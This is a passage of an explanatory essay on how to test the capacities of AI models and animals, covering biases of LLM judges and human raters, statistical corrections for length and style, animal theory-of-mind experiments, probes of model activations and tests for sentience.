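The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and any judge's verdicts. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured lengthened answers, with scores of +0.44 and +0.40 on a scale where zero means no preference. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers, at −0.12.

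Both studies included Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro among their judges, so the choice of judges does not explain the difference. The difference may come from the materials. Norman and colleagues used existing answers, which differ in quality as well as length, so other differences could hide a preference for length. Padding an answer lengthens it but adds little of value. *Judging the Judges* also compared complete answers with shortened ones, and all five of its judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Favouring a longer answer is sensible when the extra text is useful.

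The most recent models appear in a study by Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, which tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, along with two older ones. A judge may change its verdict by chance, so Lukassen and colleagues also sent each original prompt twice. They measure the effect of a cue as

share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by simple repetition.

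If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts when a cue is added and 4% when it grades the same input again, the cue's effect is 8 percentage points. On this measure, swapping the order of the answers hardly affected the 2026 judges.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing a verdict. They were more biased than the 2026 LLM judges, though the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds. Emotional tone had the largest effect on the typed decision models. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

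That fall may exaggerate the problem, because changing an answer's tone, unlike adding a false label, may make the answer worse. Both answers in these pairs were correct, and the "better" one was only meant to be clearer and more coherent. An angry or fearful rewrite of a mathematical solution may be less clear than the original, in which case preferring the other answer is not an error.

LLM judges' preferences can affect how developers build models, because developers use the judges to decide which training methods work. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between these preferences and more concrete measures of alignment (how well a model behaves as intended).

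### Correcting for length

If testers cannot remove a cue from the answers, they can try to estimate its effect and subtract it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for answer length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. The model's score is its win rate, or how often GPT-4 prefers its answers.

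Length had a large effect on this score. The baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when Dubois and colleagues asked it to be concise, but 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Some of that difference may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful, but none of it came from a change of model.

The correction uses logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how several factors affect the probability of an outcome. Its formula for the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer is

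*P* = logistic(*m* + *φ*·tanh(*d*/*σ*) + *g*),

where logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. Here *m* represents the general difference between the two models, *d* is how much longer the tested model's answer is, and *σ* is the typical size of such differences. The value of *φ* shows how strongly length affects the verdict, and *g* adjusts for the difficulty of the request. The tanh function levels off, so that a huge difference in length does not count for much more than a large one.

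Dubois and colleagues estimate these values from the judge's verdicts, then set *d* to zero to calculate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *m* = −0.2, *g* = 0 and the length term is 0.8. The model's win rate is logistic(0.6), or about 65%. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.2), or about 45%, so the model goes from beating the baseline to losing to it.

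With the correction, the baseline model's score varied only from 41.9% when its answers were concise to 51.6% when they were detailed. An older version of GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places in the ranking as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models with long answers fell 8 places. Dubois and colleagues think developers of open models may have exploited the judge's preference for length. They also found that answers with almost no content can win credit.

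The correction raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. However, these voters may also favour longer answers.

### Correcting for style in human votes

The organisation that ran Chatbot Arena applied a similar correction to the human votes, as described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Its usual ranking gives each model a strength *β*, chosen so that the differences between models predict who wins. Style control adds terms for the differences in style:

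*P*(A beats B) = logistic(*β*ₐ − *β*ᵦ + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + …).

Each *z* measures how much the answers differ in one feature, and each *γ* is the estimated effect of that feature. The features are length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. LMSYS bases each *z* on the difference divided by the total, (A − B)/(A + B), so that 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. This ratio is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 words, but about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 words.

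Length had the largest estimated effect (*γ* = 0.249), compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. The correction changed the ranks of several models considerably.

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
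| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Longer answers tend to have more formatting, so their effects are hard to separate. When LMSYS corrected for formatting but not length, the estimated effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because it then included some of the effect of length.

Human raters showed similar preferences when judging newer models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on users' choices during ordinary chats. Answers 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. When Scale AI corrected for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

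Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a longer wait with more careful thought. Correcting for loading time alone moved one version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from second place to seventh. The correction is fair if users were responding to the wait itself, but if the extra time helped the model write better answers, it takes away credit the model deserved.

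A regression that corrects existing votes for length may attribute to length some of the success that came from quality, as LMSYS acknowledges. For example, an explanation that works through a problem step by step is longer than a bare answer and often better. Controlled edits, such as padding an answer without adding information, give clearer evidence about length because researchers control what else changes.

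A correction also covers only the features someone has thought to include. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) noticed that newer models wrote more expressively, so in *Sentiment Control* it added emojis and emotional tone to the features it corrects for. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena corrected for these features, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena had separately criticised Meta for not making clear that this experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly released version to its ranking.

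## What passing or failing a controlled test shows

A tester who has controlled the known cues may infer from a pass that the system has the capacity. The inference has three steps:

1. The system passed the test.
2. The tester controlled the known cues, so a system without the capacity would probably have failed.
3. Therefore, the system probably has the capacity.

Anyone can check the first step by scoring the responses again. The second step is harder to defend because the tester may have missed a cue, as can also happen with corrections for style.

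Let *a* be the probability that a system with the capacity passes, and *b* the probability that a system without it passes. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the system has the capacity by *a*/*b*, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). The table uses invented numbers.

| Test | *a* | *b* | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
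| Cues left in | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Cues removed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Cues removed, confusing format | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.78 |

Removing cues lowers *b*, which makes a pass more convincing. A confusing format lowers *a*, so that a failure hardly changes the odds.

A research team can run sensible controls and still overestimate how far it has lowered *b*. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Almost all the babies reached for the helper, and control experiments seemed to rule out a simple preference for upward movement. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only after it was helped. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The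 first team replied that the new scenes made the climber's goal less clear. In 2024, a much larger replication of the original experiment across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

### Reading minds or reading behaviour

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli made a more general objection to the second step in tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as seeing and believing to others. Suppose a chimpanzee begs from a person whose eyes are open and ignores one whose eyes are covered. It may have inferred that only the first person can see it, or it may have learned that people with open eyes are more likely to hand over food, without understanding what seeing is.

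A chimpanzee that reads minds also has to rely on the open eyes, since it cannot observe another's seeing directly. Both explanations therefore predict the same choice, so *b* equals *a* and a pass does not help the tester decide between them. Controlling for the eyes does not help if the animal can use the direction of the head, and any new test will include some other behaviour on which the animal could base a rule.

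Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, proposed a way round this, which researchers now call the goggles test. An animal might try on two unfamiliar pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, which look the same from outside except for the colour of the rims. It then meets people wearing them. The animal has never watched anyone behave in these goggles, so it has no rule about what their wearers do and can only use its own experience of the goggles to work out which person can see.

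Chimpanzees failed some versions of this test, in which they could beg from a person or follow the person's gaze. They did better when competing for food. They preferred to steal it from behind a screen they knew was opaque rather than from behind an identical-looking one they had seen through.

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the goggles test with a false-belief test. They showed each of 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans one of two kinds of cloth barrier that looked the same from a distance. The barrier was opaque for 23 of the apes and see-through at close range for the other 24.

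All the apes then watched the same video. A man saw someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, then went behind the barrier. The costumed character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man came back, he reached towards the middle for six seconds while an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked. An ape that thought the man had seen nothing from behind the barrier should expect him to search the first box.

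Kano and colleagues scored each ape by

(*T* − *D*)/(*T* + *D*),

where *T* is the time it spent looking at the first box and *D* the time it spent looking at the other. The apes that knew the barrier as opaque favoured the first box, while the others showed no clear preference. A difference this large between the groups would occur by chance about 3% of the time (*P* = 0.033).

This is modest evidence. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during those six seconds, and the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. A strict correction for using two measures would require *P* to be below 0.025. But the result for the opaque group agreed with an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, and it held when they excluded three apes that had already taken the matching version of that test.

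The result does rule out the simplest behaviour-reading account, that apes expect people to search where they last saw an object. Both groups saw the man do the same things, so a rule about his actions alone cannot explain why they looked at different places. But an ape might learn that the barrier blocks a straight line between a face and an object, and expect people to search where that line was last clear. Kano and colleagues accept that this remains possible. An animal that tracked lines of sight this flexibly would get much of the benefit of a theory of seeing without needing to think of anyone as having an experience.

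In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) removed the other animal from view. Ravens steal each other's hidden food, and when a rival can watch, they hide food faster and stay away from it afterwards. The researchers taught ravens to look through a peephole into the next room, where a person was hiding cheese, and then let them find it. In the test, each raven received food to hide while a loudspeaker in the next room played raven sounds. The windows between the rooms were shut, but one peephole was open.

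When a peephole was open and recorded raven sounds were playing, the nine ravens tested hid their food faster, and returned less often to improve the hiding place, than when they heard real ravens with the windows and peepholes closed. They had looked through a peephole themselves, but nobody had ever watched them through one.

However, the experiment did not test the peephole separately from the recording. Every trial with an open peephole used a recording, and every trial with closed peepholes used live birds. Bugnyar and colleagues argue that a strange recording would have made the ravens cautious in general, yet the birds still hid food and went back to look at it. Playing the recording with the peephole closed would have tested this more directly. The ravens also did not reliably choose hiding places outside the peephole's view. They made an average of 2.78 caches out of view and 1.78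 within it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Andrew Whiten suggested another reply to Povinelli, based on how many rules a behaviour reader would need. Suppose an animal recognises six signs that a rival is watching and has five ways to protect its food. Linking each sign to each response takes 30 rules. If every sign instead leads to one internal state, "the rival can see", and that state leads to every response, the animal needs only 11 links. An animal that responds sensibly to a new sign in several ways at once is therefore more likely to have such a state. The ravens changed two behaviours in response to the peephole, which fits this idea, but the internal state could still stand for a clear line of sight rather than for seeing.

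Failing the goggles test does not rule out mind-reading. Whiten (1998), in *Triangulation, intervening variables, and experience projection*, points out that the test covers only one kind, in which an animal projects its own experience onto others. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result on a test of this type, but the dogs might still work out what others can see in some other way.

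### When a failure misleads

Dogs also often failed, for years, to find the reward in a task meant to test whether they know that hidden objects continue to exist. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz describe the task in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*. The experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container out of sight, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Later research suggested that the container had distracted the dogs and they were following it. Dogs did better on other tests of the same ability.

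Language models can fail for reasons that a person reading the question would not think of. They process text as tokens, which may hold several digits. If a program splits 1234567 into groups of three from the left, it gets 123, 456 and 7, while 654321 becomes 654 and 321. The final groups, 7 and 321, have different numbers of digits, which makes the two numbers harder to add. Splitting from the right gives 1, 234 and 567, so 567 lines up with 321. Voudouris and colleagues report that splitting from the right can greatly improve models' arithmetic. A wrong answer in the usual format may therefore result more from how the program splits the digits than from an inability to add.

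Whether a model passes can also depend on the form of response the test requires. In 2024 Hu and Frank found that some small language models gave grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones, but did badly when asked to judge which sentences were grammatical.

Reliance on a cue also doesn't prove that the capacity is missing. Male grayling butterflies, for example, can see colour but ignore it when they chase females. Shah and colleagues' image networks, by contrast, relied on the added digits so completely that they needed new training to tell cars from trucks. To distinguish these cases, the tester has to remove the cue and see whether the system can still do the task without further training.

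### Morgan's Canon and the mimicry trap

When two explanations fit the same behaviour, researchers who study animals often apply Morgan's Canon, a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. It advises against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Clever Hans is the standard example of why the rule is useful. Morgan later added that the rule does not exclude a higher faculty when independent evidence shows that the animal has it.

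The rule is less helpful when it is unclear which explanation is simpler. The chimpanzees that learned 17 separate rules for a matching task needed no general concept, but "choose the same picture" is a much shorter description of what they did. A researcher who always prefers the lower faculty will also seldom overestimate an animal's abilities but often underestimate them.

The primatologist Frans de Waal called the second error "anthropodenial". He argued that if two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that they do so for similar reasons. This argument is stronger for a chimpanzee than for a language model, which shares no recent ancestor with us. The philosopher Cameron Buckner identified the related mistake of "anthropofabulation", holding animals to a standard that people do not meet either. A test that failed any subject for using a rule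 of thumb would also fail the students who used the less reliable cue to hunt artificial prey.

Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* (2026) extends these criticisms to AI. The trap begins with a firm belief that some kind of being cannot have a certain capacity. When such a being does something that would normally count as evidence of that capacity, the believer relabels it as imitation or surface patterning. Any other performance could be relabelled in the same way, so none would change the belief.

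Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insects, gives bumblebees as one example. Bees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a reward. When their turn came, they rolled the nearest ball, though the other bee had moved one further away, so they were not simply copying. Some people still dismissed this as reflex. He also cites Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poetry prompted eighteen prominent men to examine her in 1772. They confirmed that she had written it, but Thomas Jefferson denied that she was a poet. Gilestro compares only the form of the reasoning in these cases, not the wrongs involved.

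Gilestro proposes a "concession test" to tell healthy doubt from the trap. The sceptic has to say what evidence would be enough. The answer must describe a test that someone could run, it must apply equally to people and animals, and it must not change once the results arrive.

Many claims about shortcuts pass this test easily. McCoy and colleagues suspected that BERT relied on word overlap, and they would have been wrong if it had scored well on the HANS items where overlap pointed to the wrong answer. Current models score highly on sentence pairs without the best-known cues, which is evidence against the claim that they can only use those cues. A sceptic who dismissed both results in advance would fall into Gilestro's trap.

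Sceptics often reject a benchmark only after a model has passed it, but this can be reasonable. Niven and Kao had good grounds to do so when they traced BERT's score on the argument test to cues in the data. It can also be fair to object to how a model reached its answer, since a tester needs to know whether the method will work on other cases. Gilestro accepts both points and treats these objections as warning signs of the trap only when someone uses them indiscriminately. He also claims that anyone who denies intelligence to language models now bears the burden of proof, but this depends on a broad definition of intelligence and a contested reading of the evidence. By the same standard, people who credit a model with a capacity should also say which failures would change their minds.

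### Patterns of errors

Two systems can succeed at the same task by different methods. If they do, they will probably find different items hard, which an overall score doesn't show.

Researchers trained 11 rats and 45 people to choose between two kinds of computer-drawn object. The correct one had a concave body with three spheres attached in a horizontal line. The researchers then tested both groups on new images in which the objects' size, position, lighting or rotation had changed. People were right 94% of the time and rats 62%, while guessing would have scored 50%, so both had learned something that carried over to new images.

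Across 287 pairs of images, the correlation between the rats' accuracy and the people's was only 0.18. Noise in the data lowered the highest possible correlation from 1 to about 0.60, and dividing 0.18 by 0.60 gives a corrected correlation of 0.30. How hard a pair was for rats was therefore only weakly related to how hard it was for people.

The researchers also used an artificial neural network to select pairs. Its early layers respond to simple visual patterns and its later layers to more complex combinations. Rats did better on pairs that only the early layers could distinguish (65%) than on pairs that only the later layers could distinguish (56%), while people did the opposite. The rats' accuracy also varied with the difference in brightness between the two objects, but they did better than chance on some pairs where that difference had disappeared or reversed, so brightness could not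 explain all their success.

These results make it unlikely that rats and people solved the task in the same way. They do not show exactly what the rats did, because the network accounted for only part of the variation in the rats' accuracy. Even if rats and people had made similar errors, they could have made them for different reasons, because a blurred image is hard for almost any method.

Language models' errors can reflect their training. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* cites research in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was unlikely text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. Training a model to predict words would produce this pattern.

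Correct answers can similarly come from different rules. In ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside, the solver works out how one coloured grid becomes another. Researchers asked AI models and people to state the rule they had used. When their grids were correct, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. Some of the models' rules were about the numbers that stood for colours in the text version. The stated rules usually matched the grids, but as with Balepur and colleagues' written explanations, a match does not prove that the rule produced the answer.

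### Looking inside a model

Researchers can examine what happens inside an AI model as it works, which Pfungst could not do with Hans. One method is to train a small program, called a probe, to predict something about the model's behaviour from its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes an input.

Asadi and colleagues found that models answer questions about missing pictures. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether a model's activations reveal when it answers without using a picture it has been given. The answer alone doesn't show this, so they labelled answers by a rule of thumb. They called an answer a "mirage" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and sound if, without the picture, the model said it was unsure or could not answer.

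The probe could have learned to spot a question's topic rather than a mirage, so the researchers paraphrased each question four times. For the main comparison, they trained the probe on pairs of answers about the same picture, one a mirage and the other sound, so guessing would be right half the time. They also trained a simple text classifier on only the words of the answers.

| Benchmark | Ovis: activations | Ovis: words only | Qwen: activations | Qwen: words only |
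|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The activations of both models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, predicted the labels better than the words did, though sometimes only slightly. On MedXpertQA, Ovis's activations did better by 1.3 points. The researchers tried three ways of averaging the activations and reported whichever scored highest on held-out examples, which makes the probes look a little better than they are.

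Another probe compared the activations with and without the picture and reached 97% for Ovis on VQA-RAD. But the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the picture, so this probe may have partly learned the labelling rule.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses this information to answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues accept that their evidence is only correlational. They hypothesise that models sometimes follow cues in the text and sometimes form something like a false picture. To test this, researchers would have to change the relevant activations and see whether the answers change as predicted. Gilestro cites similar work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers altered internal features linked to particular concepts and the model's behaviour changed predictably.

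Evidence about a model's internals would not settle every dispute about its capacities. For example, if changing a model's internal representation of a chessboard changes its next move, the model uses that representation to choose moves. Whether it also understands chess depends on what we mean by "understand".

### Tests for sentience

Sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain and pleasure, is especially hard to test because nobody can check the result against the feeling itself. With animals, researchers look for behaviour that pain would explain. For example, hermit crabs given small electric shocks leave a poor shell more readily than a good one, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the shell's value rather than merely reacting by reflex.

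A language model can produce similar behaviour for another reason. Its training text contains many descriptions of people in pain and of what they give up to avoid it. If a tester tells the model that scoring points in a game will cause it pain, it may give up the points because people in those descriptions would. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. The system meets the criteria for sentience by drawing on human descriptions of sentient behaviour, whether or not it feels anything and whether or not anyone meant to deceive. In the terms used earlier, training raises *b* until it is close to *a*. A crab has no such text, so the same behaviour is better evidence of sentience in a crab.

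Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober reach a similar conclusion by analogy with biological mimicry. Some harmless flies have stripes that mimic a wasp's, so a bird that knew about such flies would be wrong to infer a sting from the stripes alone. People treat fluent talk about feelings as a sign of consciousness, the capacity for experience of any kind. If a chatbot talks this way because its developers trained it to resemble human speakers, its talk is not good evidence that it is conscious.

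Both arguments weaken the evidence for sentience, but neither provides evidence against it. Biologists know that a fly with the stripes of a stinging insect has no sting because they have examined such flies, not because the stripes are mimicry. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that a mimic could be conscious and that other evidence might show it.

One reply is that the best way to imitate a capacity may be to acquire it. A program that gives the right answer to any sum, including sums nobody has written down before, has to calculate somehow, because one that cannot calculate will eventually give a wrong answer. The argument is less convincing for pain, since nobody has shown that a system must feel pain to keep producing suitable sentences about it.

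A second objection is that children also learn to talk about their feelings by copying adults. But babies cry before they can speak, and they have nervous systems like those of the adults they copy. Children's words are only a small part of the evidence that they feel pain.

Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed keeping an AI system away from human writing about consciousness and then testing whether it develops such ideas on its own. That would remove the most obvious source of imitation, but it is hard to do this with a model that needs vast amounts of human text. Ordinary stories, letters and conversations are full of references to feelings, and a model trained without those references might lack the words to take the test.

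Birch and Andrews would rather look for kinds of internal processing that accompany feeling in animals than rely on behaviour. A sceptic who names such a process in advance would pass Gilestro's concession test, although Gilestro leaves consciousness out of his argument. But researchers disagree about which processes matter, and using a probe cannot resolve that disagreement. If a probe found activity linked to pain in a language model, the activity might only represent pain as the subject of the text, as it presumably would when the model was summarising a medical leaflet.
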